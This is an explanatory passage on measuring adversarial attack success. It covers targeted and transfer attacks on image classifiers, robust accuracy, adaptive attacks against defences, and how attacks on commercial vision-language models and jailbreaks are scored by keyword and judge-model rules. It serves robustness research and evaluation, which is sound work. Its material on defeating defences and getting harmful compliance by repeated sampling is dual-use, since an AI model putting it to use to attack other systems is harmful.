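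More steps don't help every attack. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and cross-entropy as the loss, targeted success on ResNet-50 was 0.7% after 20 steps and 0.6% after 300. Plain PGD's success rate might therefore have stayed near zero in the July 2026 experiment even with more steps.

Other attacks can do far better than 11.7%. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues tested L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to apply, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a bound of 16/255 and 300 steps. Its targeted success was 84.3% on Swin and 41.5% on ViT. Hanrui Wang and colleagues did not test L2T, so the number of steps is only one possible reason for the difference. But near-zero targeted transfer is not a general property of standard models at this bound.

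OPS appears in both studies, with a targeted rate on Swin of 24.8% in the February benchmark and 4.4% in the July experiment. The benchmark's OPS row is weak evidence about the effect of more steps because it may contain an error. That row also lists a targeted rate of 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, where no other attack in the table exceeds 0.2%.

### When the untargeted rate is the right one

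For some attackers, any error is enough. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives the example of malware changed slightly so that a classifier labels it benign, which defeats the classifier's purpose. With only two labels, the untargeted and targeted goals are the same. An untargeted rate can also be the right measure with more labels if every wrong label serves the attacker, as when someone wants to ruin a photo collection's automatic tags.

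Untargeted scoring also works better when the labels are few and distinct. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) considers untargeted attacks sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes differ clearly and reading a "3" as an "8" is a real mistake. When classes are similar, an untargeted attack can succeed by getting one breed of terrier labelled as another, which may not matter.

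A second argument for untargeted rates is that we can't rank attacks when their targeted rates are near zero. At 4/255, six of the seven attacks in the July 2026 experiment had an average targeted rate of 0.0%. The seventh, OPS, averaged 0.3%, entirely from four successes on the 500 images against ConvNeXt-B. Zero successes in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, so the test can't reliably separate any of these attacks. Hanrui Wang and colleagues call this protocol overly strict and advise against using it as the main test.

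Untargeted rates can hide differences too. Zhao, Liu and Larson sent 100 targeted adversarial images from each method to Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels. They counted an untargeted success if the true class was missing from the list and a targeted success if the target class was on it, treating similar labels as the same.

| Loss function | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
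|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51% | 7% |
| Po+Trip | 44% | 8% |
| Logit | 51% | 18% |

The cross-entropy and logit losses tie on untargeted success, but the logit loss produces the chosen label more than twice as often. The untargeted and targeted success rates come from the same images, so anyone who runs a targeted attack can report both with almost no extra work. An attack designed to be untargeted would probably have a higher untargeted success rate.

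### How the choice of target class moves the rate

A targeted rate also depends on which wrong label the attacker has to produce. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* distinguishes between average, best and worst cases. In the average case, the researchers pick a wrong label at random. In the other two, they attack every wrong label and report the easiest one as the best case or the hardest as the worst. This takes a lot of computation with 1,000 labels, so for ImageNet they sampled 100 of them.

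A cheaper approach uses the model's own probabilities. The "least likely" target is the label to which the model gives the lowest probability for the unaltered image:

t = argmin_k p(k | x).

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* introduced attacks that target the class the model ranks least likely, in order to produce more interesting mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an airplane. The easiest target is usually the class the model ranks second, and reaching it is almost the same task as causing any error.

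Zhao, Liu and Larson measured the effect by moving the target class down the list of predictions for the original image.

| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

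Cross-entropy is the best of the three methods when the target is the second-ranked class and the worst at every other rank in the table. A random target nearly always ranks far lower than second. Interpolating linearly between the ranks in the table and averaging over all ranks gives a random-target success rate of about 45% for cross-entropy and 70% for logit. Testing only second-ranked targets would produce much higher rates and favor cross-entropy, which is the wrong loss for most other targets.

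Random targets also make results less stable. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) reports that transfer results fluctuated with the targets drawn, since a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane. The fixed target classes in the 2017 competition's image set remove this variation, but they are fairly hard targets. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) found that their probabilities were close to zero before the attack.

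The choice of target label matters less for an attack strong enough to reach almost any label. The same paper tested an attack that uses several surrogates and may also query the target model. On 100 images, it reached the second most likely label and the competition's target every time, and the least likely label 97% of the time. The average number of queries differed more, at 1.02, 1.64 and 2.20 respectively. When success rates are this close to 100%, the number of queries is a better measure of difficulty.

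The model's probabilities are only a rough guide to which wrong label is easiest for an attack to reach. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for measuring robustness, includes targeted attacks that try only the nine wrong labels the model rates highest, because trying all 999 on ImageNet would take too long. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet pictures on which AutoAttack fails but an attack aimed at a lower-ranked label succeeds, the 18th for one picture and the 52nd for the other.

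Probability rankings also differ between models, so the least likely label on the surrogate may not be the least likely on the target model. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing target labels by meaning, using a language model to find the labels most and least similar to the true one. It treats these as the best and worst cases for the attacker. Every image with the same true label then gets the same pair of target labels, whichever model is under attack. But labels with similar meanings can have pictures that look quite different, so the most similar label won't always be the easiest to reach.

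## Can a success rate tell how robust a model is?

In the July 2026 experiment, Hanrui Wang and colleagues also ran their seven attacks directly on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with full access to its weights and ε = 4/255. On the same 500 images, P2FA succeeded 2.0% of the time, OPS 13.4% and PGD 32.2%. A researcher who tried only P2FA might have concluded that the model resists attack on 98% of images.

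If an attack finds a mislabelled image within the L-infinity bound, the model has a weakness there, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible attack could achieve with the same images, ε and access to the target. PGD's 32.2% is a lower bound too, since it took only ten steps and a longer run might have found more errors.

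Transfer rates usually give a much looser bound, because the attacker can't see the target model. PGD examples computed on a standard ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained one only 0.4% of the time. That rate is correct, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how robust the model is.

Random testing can miss failures that an attacker could find by searching for them deliberately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

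### Robust accuracy and the worst attack on each image

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of images that a model classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the bound. Researchers can rarely check every possible change, so they run several attacks and count an image as correct only if the model gets it right under all of them:

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σ_i min_a [f(a(x_i)) = y_i].

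Here a runs over the attacks, a(x_i) is the altered version of image i, and the bracket equals 1 if the model's label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The attacker may also leave an image unchanged, so any image that the model already misclassifies counts as wrong. A better attack could find more errors, so this estimate is an upper bound on the ideal figure.

The table shows five images under three attacks, with 1 where the model is still correct.

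| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Correct under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The model's average accuracy over the three attacks is 73%, and its accuracy under the most successful single attack is 60%. But it classifies only image 1 correctly under all three attacks, so its robust accuracy is 20%. A fourth attack that never succeeded would inflate the average to 80% and leave the other two figures unchanged.

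Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an extreme example in which 100 attacks each fool a model on a different one of 100 images. The worst single attack leaves 99% accuracy, but the robust accuracy is zero because every image has an attack that fools the model. In practice, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the result for the worst single attack is often very close to the result for the worst attack on each image.

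The per-image score assumes that the attacker can try every attack on an image and see which one works. Goodfellow notes that this may not hold if a service bans accounts that probe it, or if the model's outputs are partly random. An attacker who has a copy of the model can test the attacks in private.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports a similar contrast in a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. A model's average robustness across the attacks can improve while its worst-case score stays below random guessing. A model can do worse than guessing because an attack steers it away from the right label, which a random guess would sometimes pick.

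### The defence scores of the 2017 competition

The 2017 competition ranked defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks that processed every image. Kurakin and colleagues later computed each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack.

| Place | Team | Average accuracy | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
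| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence labelled 95.3% of altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% (592 of 5,000) under its worst attack. The entry in 24th place had the highest worst-case score, 53.6%.

One bad result barely changes a defence's average, just as it barely changes an attack's score. Judging by TSAIL's points, the average covers 145 attacks. Some were targeted attacks, which seldom transferred and so raised most defences' averages.

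Even 53.6% probably overestimates robust accuracy. It was calculated for one attack at a time, and counting an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all 145 attacks would give the same figure or a lower one. The attackers also had no access to the defences.

Such a score can fall a long way under later attacks. TSAIL's defence, HGD, trains a network to remove perturbations before classification. In the February 2026 benchmark, OPS fooled HGD about 98% of the time without access to its weights.

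### Attacks that fail for technical reasons

A white-box tester knows the model's weights, but an attack can still fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Brendel and colleagues list poor settings, too few steps and masked gradients. Masked gradients give the attacker no useful direction, even though the model mislabels some nearby images. In 2019 they compared several defences' claimed accuracy under attack with the best result from an outside test.

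| Defence | Test | Claimed accuracy | After outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | MNIST, up to 112 pixels changed | 99.06% | 3.6% |
| Logit pairing | small ImageNet pictures, ε = 16/255 | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model | ε = 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.42% |
| Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model | ε = 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.71% |

The first two claimed figures fell sharply and the last two barely changed, so no single correction would have fixed all four. How far a given attack falls short also varies from model to model. In Brendel and colleagues' tests, PGD left the CIFAR-10 model with 57.1% accuracy and their stronger attack left it with 57.0%. On the MNIST model, PGD left 60.1% and the stronger attack left 49.1%.

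*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Carlini and colleagues published the same year, recommends checks that can expose a faulty white-box attack:

- An iterated attack should do at least as well as a single-step one.
- A larger ε should never lower the success rate. At half the pixel scale, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
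- A white-box attack should beat transfer attacks and attacks that use no gradients. If it doesn't, the model may be masking its gradients.

The last check shows that transfer rates can also be used to test the white-box attack. The first check doesn't apply to transfer, because there FGSM can have a higher success rate than its iterated form even when both work correctly.

Masked gradients still make some attacks fail. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies classifiers that read marks on ballots, found that rounding can cause this. If a model is so confident that the computer rounds the true label's probability to exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss is zero and the attack makes no progress. Using a different loss function solved the problem.

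*Keep It Real* (2025) used a large ε to check defences that compress an image before classifying it. Under 400 steps of PGD, every model except Hyperprior failed. The paper attributes Hyperprior's apparent robustness to masked gradients, since a change that large should defeat any of these models.

The most important advice in Carlini and colleagues' guide is to use adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. The July 2026 experiment shows why. DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model (a network that removes noise step by step), had an error rate of 4.8% on unaltered images. PGD aimed at the classifier alone raised it to only 6.0%. When Hanrui Wang and colleagues also computed the gradient through a similar but simpler cleaning step, the error rate rose to 63.6%. The average success rate over the eight cleaning defences they tested was 16.5%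 when the attack targeted the classifier alone and 79.5% when it also took the cleaning into account, at the same bound of 4/255.

### AutoAttack, RobustBench and what they leave open

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, made it harder for a model to appear robust only because it was tested with weak attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes its four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one untargeted and one targeted. The third looks for the nearest point at which the label changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable lost much of their accuracy under this test.

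RobustBench is a public leaderboard that reports each model's accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack. Its usual L-infinity bounds are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely accepted. For some models, small cuts to AutoAttack's computation make little difference to the measured accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

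Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack does not show how close it comes to the best possible attack, so a model's high robustness score may still reflect a weak test. They run a larger pool of attacks and record the smallest successful perturbation any of them finds for each image. They compare AutoAttack with the pool using the area between a model's clean accuracy and its accuracy curve under attack. A score of 100% means that AutoAttack matches the pool at every ε.

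AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% for L-infinity perturbations on 13 models that were not used to design the paper's own combination of attacks. This is reassuring for these models, but the attacks in the pool all rely on gradients, so many of them could fail at once on a model that masks its gradients.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a proof can give a lower bound by guaranteeing that no perturbation within ε changes the model's answer on certain images. One MNIST defence that Brendel and colleagues tested was claimed to have 94.2% accuracy under any change up to 0.1 of the pixel scale. Their attack reduced its accuracy to 69.5% at 0.15, which is beyond the guarantee. Such proofs cover only the images tested, and most work only for networks designed with them in mind.

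### When the attacker can choose a defended surrogate

A transfer test can understate a model's vulnerability because the surrogate is unsuitable. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* measured this effect with nine attacks and 181 models. Most benchmarks generate adversarial examples on undefended surrogates. The study also tried defended ones, most of them adversarially trained, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For each dataset, it used the least robust, the median and the most robust defended models as surrogates. The table gives average error rates for defended targets, and its last row uses the median surrogate.

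| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.28% | 28.34% |
| Best attack from undefended surrogates | 16.89% | 32.01% |
| Best attack from the median defended surrogate | 29.47% | 36.41% |

On CIFAR-10, the best attack from undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by 4.61 points, and the best attack from the median defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the drops were 3.67 and 8.07 points, a ratio of 2.20. The study's own ratio for ImageNet is 2.15 because it is based on a game in which the defender also chooses the best strategy, which sometimes uses an undefended model.

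These multiples are large partly because the first drop was so small. The ratio of the error rates, which include clean errors, is only 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 1.14 on ImageNet. The drop in accuracy better measures what the attack added, but it is more informative in percentage points than as a multiple. A loss of 17 points is serious, though most of the defended models' correct answers did not change.

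Defended surrogates work less well than undefended ones when the target is undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, the nine attacks caused errors 77.4% of the time on average with undefended surrogates, and at most 28.2% with any of the three defended ones. An attacker therefore does best with a surrogate of the same kind as the target, defended or undefended, and a test that uses only one kind of surrogate understates the threat to targets of the other kind.

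The strongest white-box attack is not necessarily the strongest for transfer. AutoAttack's transfer success rate against the defended CIFAR-10 models was at most 25.05%, compared with 29.47% for VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack. Conversely, OPS led the transfer tests on standard models in July 2026 but did less than half as well as PGD in the white-box test at the start of this section.

### The best surrogate for each image

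*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026) applies the per-image worst case to transfer. It makes adversarial versions of 2,000 fake pictures on each of 60 detectors, with a bound of 8/255. The attacks are AutoAttack and CW-EOT, a variant of the C&W attack that must also work when the picture is slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled. For each target detector, an image counts as a success if the target classifies any version made on an allowed surrogate as real.

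| How the surrogate is chosen | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Better of the two on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the other 59 detectors | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best for each image, dissimilar surrogates only | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Best for each image, any of the other 59 | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| White-box attack on the target | 99.78% | 99.96% | – |

The second row excludes surrogates that share the target's basic network design or that trained on all of its fake training pictures. The success rate is still 64.48%, far above the averages of 7.21% and 19.52%. A defender who saw only the averages would badly underestimate how many fakes could get through.

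But 64.48% overstates what an attacker should expect from a single try. Under the stricter rule, each target has 30 or 40 allowed surrogates, so the attacker gets 60 or 80 versions of every picture and needs only one to work. An attacker without feedback from the target wouldn't know which one to send, and the study describes these figures as upper bounds for that attacker. They are still lower bounds on the detector's weakness, as the white-box row confirms.

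Some of the gain may come from the number of tries alone. A picture that a detector only just recognises as fake might be classified as real after almost any change, and trying 80 changes gives many chances for this to happen. Testing the same number of random perturbations would show how much of the 64.48% depends on the surrogates.

### Dividing by the white-box rate

A low transfer rate can mean that the attack transfers badly or that the target is hard to fool even with full access. To separate the two, Hanrui Wang and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the same attack's white-box rate on the target:

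normalised transfer rate = transfer rate / white-box success rate on the target.

If an attack transfers to a robust model 10% of the time and succeeds 20% of the time with full access to it, the normalised rate is 50%, meaning the attack succeeds half as often without full access.

A small denominator can make the ratio misleading. The table shows three results for transfer between adversarially trained models at ε = 4/255, again on 500 images.

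| Attack | Surrogate → target | Transfer rate | White-box rate on target | Normalised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Swin-B → ViT-B | 13.6% | 42.0% | 32% |
| OPS | Swin-B → ViT-B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 79% |
| OPS | Swin-B → ConvNeXt-B | 1.6% | 4.4% | 36% |

On ViT-B, PGD and OPS transfer almost equally well, with 68 and 69 successes. OPS has more than twice the normalised rate only because it is the weaker white-box attack. Normalising was meant to correct for a robust target, but here it raises the score of an attack that does badly on that target. Dividing both transfer rates by 42.0%, the higher of the two white-box rates, gives 32% for PGD and 33% for OPS.

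The last row also shows how a few images can change the normalised rate. OPS fooled ConvNeXt-B on just 8 images by transfer and 22 with full access, so three more successful transfers would have raised the rate from 36% to 50%. Another problem is that an attack that transferred on 36% of images and always succeeded with full access would get the same 36%, although it would be far more dangerous.

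The two attacks may have fooled the model on different images, so 36% does not mean that 8 of those 22 images transferred. Giving both counts beside the percentage would let readers see when it is based on so few successes.

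## What counts as success when the target model answers in text?

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question or instruction, and answers in text. The classifier rule that Xiaosen Wang and colleagues use, f(x′) ≠ y, doesn't carry over because the rule needs one true label y, and a photograph may have several correct descriptions, such as "two men in a boat" and "a fishing trip".

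Comparing the answers before and after the attack isn't enough to tell whether it succeeded, because these models usually choose their words partly at random and can describe the same unaltered picture in two different ways.

A model may also refuse to answer. Suppose that, out of 100 altered pictures, it describes what the attacker wanted for 40, describes the original content for 30 and refuses the other 30. The targeted success rate is 40% of all pictures, or 57% of those it answered. If the attacker only wanted to prevent a correct description, refusals also count as successes and the rate is 70%. Readers can calculate all three rates if refusals are reported separately. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier result this way, with 22% success and 5% refusals for the attack SSA-CWA on Google's Bard.

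Vague answers such as "a blurry, abstract image" are harder to classify. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that when SSA-CWA failed to produce the intended description, 21% of GPT-4o's answers and 75% of Gemini-2.0's were vague. The attack's targeted success rate was 9% on GPT-4o and 4% on Gemini-2.0. If both sets of figures come from the same images, counting vague answers as successes would raise the rates to about 28% and 76%, and Gemini-2.0 would appear less robust than GPT-4o instead of more robust.

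### One answer under seven rules

In an invented example, a photograph shows a bowl of oranges on a table, and the attacker wants the model to describe a dog running on a beach. The model describes the altered photograph as "A brown dog lying on a table next to a bowl of oranges." It describes the attacker's picture of the dog as "A brown dog runs along a sandy beach."

| Rule for success | Result here | Verdict |
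|---|---|---|
| The description changes | a dog has appeared | success |
| The model answers a question about the original wrongly | "What fruit is in the bowl?" "Oranges." | failure |
| At least one keyword matches (dog, running, beach) | 1 of 3 | success |
| At least half of the keywords match | 1 of 3 | failure |
| All keywords match | 1 of 3 | failure |
| A judge rates the two descriptions above 0.3 for similarity | 0.5, say | success |
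| The judge rates them above 0.7 | 0.5 | failure |

People asked whether the attack worked could reasonably disagree too, unless someone had first told them whether the dog alone was enough.

### Questions with known answers

Visual questions come closest to the classifier rule. Hanrui Wang and colleagues used 500 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and kept only those that every system in the comparison answered correctly before the attack. Their systems combined one language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with four image encoders, which turn pixels into numbers the language model can use.

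When the attacker had full access to the system that used the standard encoder, CLIP, the attack caused wrong answers 35.0% of the time at ε = 4/255 and 39.6% at 16/255, so quadrupling the bound added less than 5 percentage points. On a standard image classifier, PGD already succeeded on every image at 4/255.

The questions may limit the attack success rate, because a model that can make out nothing in the picture will still get about half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. A rate of 35% on visual questions could therefore be close to the highest possible, in which case it shouldn't be compared with 35% on ImageNet. Asking the same questions about a blank picture would show the limit.

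### Keywords and similarity scores

Attacks on commercial models are often targeted, but the target is usually another picture instead of a label. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested their attack, M-Attack, mainly on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude-3.5. They used 100 photographs from the 2017 competition, without its labels, and an L-infinity bound of 16/255. They scored the models' answers in two ways.

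For the keyword rule, people wrote several keywords for each target picture. GPT-4o then checked which of these keywords, or close synonyms, appeared in the target model's description of the altered photograph. The thresholds for success were 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, or roughly one keyword, half of them and all of them. The researchers checked 20% of the results by hand.

Under the similarity rule, the target model described both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a language model judge rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The judge's instructions define 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". The judge is also instructed to rate descriptions as similar when one merely adds information, so a description that mentions both the dog and the oranges can pass.

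Later papers have adopted the keyword rule with small differences. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) describes it as matching at least one, at least two or all three of three keywords. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* requires the matched share to exceed the threshold. For a picture with four keywords, one match is exactly 0.25, so it would pass under "at least" and fail under "exceeds". (Taken literally, "exceeds" would also make the 1.0 threshold impossible to pass.)

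*Pushing the Frontier* also used 100 photographs from the 2017 set at 16/255, but on six newer models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It compares M-Attack with an improved version, M-Attack-V2. The table averages the published rates over the models in each paper.

| Rule | M-Attack, three models (2025) | M-Attack, six models (2026) | M-Attack-V2, six models (2026) |
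|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, 0.25 | 62.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| Keywords, 0.5 | 41.7% | 49.7% | 67.5% |
| Keywords, 1.0 | 9.0% | 20.2% | 30.7% |
| Similarity above 0.3 | 67.3% | 62.0% | 81.2% |

M-Attack did slightly worse on the newer models by the similarity rule but more than twice as well by the strictest keyword rule. The newer models may write longer descriptions that happen to mention more keywords, or the judge may match keywords more loosely, since the second paper replaced GPT-4o with GPT-6.1 Sol for both tasks.

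Results for an older attack, AttackVLM, offer some support for these explanations. It almost never succeeds by the similarity rule, yet it matched at least one keyword for 4–9% of pictures in the first paper and 11–18% in the second. In the second paper's tests at different bounds, its rate on GPT-6 Astra was 12% at 4/255 and 14% at 16/255. Because the rate barely changes with the bound, it probably consists mostly of chance matches, such as when both pictures contain a person. Scoring descriptions of the unaltered photographs would measure the rate of chance matches directly.

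### How far the threshold moves the rate

Li, Zhao and colleagues also ran M-Attack and a rival, AnyAttack, on 1,000 images and reported the similarity rule at several thresholds.

| Threshold | M-Attack on GPT-4o | AnyAttack on GPT-4o | M-Attack, mean of three models | AnyAttack, mean of three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 60.8% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 37.1% | 6.3% |
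| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 23.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

The images and answers are the same in every row, but M-Attack's average falls from 60.8% to 2.8%. On GPT-4o, M-Attack looks about twice as good as AnyAttack at 0.3 and more than seven times as good at 0.5. On Claude-3.5, AnyAttack leads 21.1% to 19.4% at 0.3, but M-Attack leads 5.5% to 4.6% at 0.5. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

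Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o by 25 points. The rates at 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, so the judge apparently uses only a few of the possible scores.

The attacker's goal matters as much as the threshold. At 16/255, *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports "fooling" and targeted rates of 97% and 79% on GPT-4o, 89% and 67% on Gemini-2.0, and 67% and 26% on Claude-3.5. It also reports a targeted rate of 7% for M-Attack on Claude-3.5, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues had reported 29% using the similarity rule.

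### When the judge is wrong

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make an AI system misbehave) can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and are measured accurately enough to support the comparison. Their examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to comply with harmful requests, but the argument applies to any rate that depends on a judge.

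Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

In their example, an attack truly succeeds 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures follow if the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. On the second system, an attack that never worked would still score 30%.

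If TPR and FPR are known, we can solve for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the second system, this gives (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%. To estimate the two error rates, people must label a sample of answers from each target model, using a written definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and, where relevant, each attack. They cite a jailbreak study whose judges often misclassified one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

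A judge may also be scoring its own answers. GPT-6.1 Sol is both a target and the judge in *Pushing the Frontier*, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output. It's unclear whether this would raise or lower a similarity score when Sol wrote both descriptions. Rescoring a sample with a different judge would help to answer this.

Keywords written by a model instead of a person add another source of error. *Pushing the Frontier* compared the two kinds on 100 target pictures and found that they led to the same verdict 87–93% of the time, depending on the threshold. But the overall success rates differed by up to 9 points, which is more than the gap between some attacks.

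### Asking more than once

If an altered picture has probability p of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 20% for every picture, the success rate is 20% with one try and 67% with the best of five. If instead the attack always works on a fifth of the pictures and never on the rest, both rates are 20%. A single-try rate therefore can't be converted into a best-of-five rate without repeated answers for each picture.

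Chouldechova and colleagues found that an earlier jailbreak study compared two methods that had different numbers of tries per request. One method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses to each request, while the other scored 31% with only one response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a high temperature (which makes answers more random). Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once.

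Repetition is also useful for measuring precision. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), which attacks models that anyone can download, reports the mean and standard deviation over four runs. Three tables in *Pushing the Frontier* give results for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna with apparently identical settings, but the success rates are 58%, 72% and 76%. With 100 pictures, randomness in the model's answers alone would give the difference between two runs a standard deviation of at most about 7 points, so something else may have changed, such as the altered pictures or the service.

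Small test sets add sampling error, a problem that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also raises for red teaming. When *Pushing the Frontier* repeated its test on 1,000 pictures with five of the six models, M-Attack-V2's average fell from 78% to 70% and M-Attack's fell from 57% to 49%. The lead stayed at about 21 points, so it changed much less than either rate.

### Averages over models that change

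A researcher can keep a copy of ResNet-50 and test it again years later, but commercial models run on the provider's computers, and the provider can update or withdraw them. Gemini has since replaced Bard, for example, so nobody can repeat the SSA-CWA test on the original system. *Pushing the Frontier* acknowledges that its rates may change as providers update their models.

Such shifts can be large, as two versions of the paper show. The February 2026 version reported results for GPT-5, Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a later version replaced those models with newer ones. The table shows M-Attack-V2's success rates under the similarity rule.

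| Version of the paper | GPT model | Claude model | Gemini model | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (GPT-5, Claude 4.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 100% | 30% | 97% | 76% |
| Later (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 60% | 97% | 95% | 84% |

The mean rose by 8 points, even though the rate fell by 40 points for the GPT model and rose by 67 points for the Claude model. The judge also changed between the versions, but a judge that was simply stricter or more lenient would have moved all the rates in the same direction. The original M-Attack's rates moved the same way, falling from 98% to 40% on the GPT models and rising from 8% to 85% on the Claude models. Commercial vision-language models are therefore not a stable pool, and a statement such as "Claude is the hardest target" can go out of date within months.

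A paper can avoid some of this by giving the exact model version, the date of the test, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. If it also publishes the altered pictures, others can try them on newer models. Publishing every answer lets others apply a new judge or threshold even when the models that gave the answers no longer exist. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often can't correct a faulty comparison afterwards unless they logged their data in great detail. A paper can also include a few downloadable models, as *Pushing the Frontier* does with Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, so that later studies have at least some targets that stay the same.
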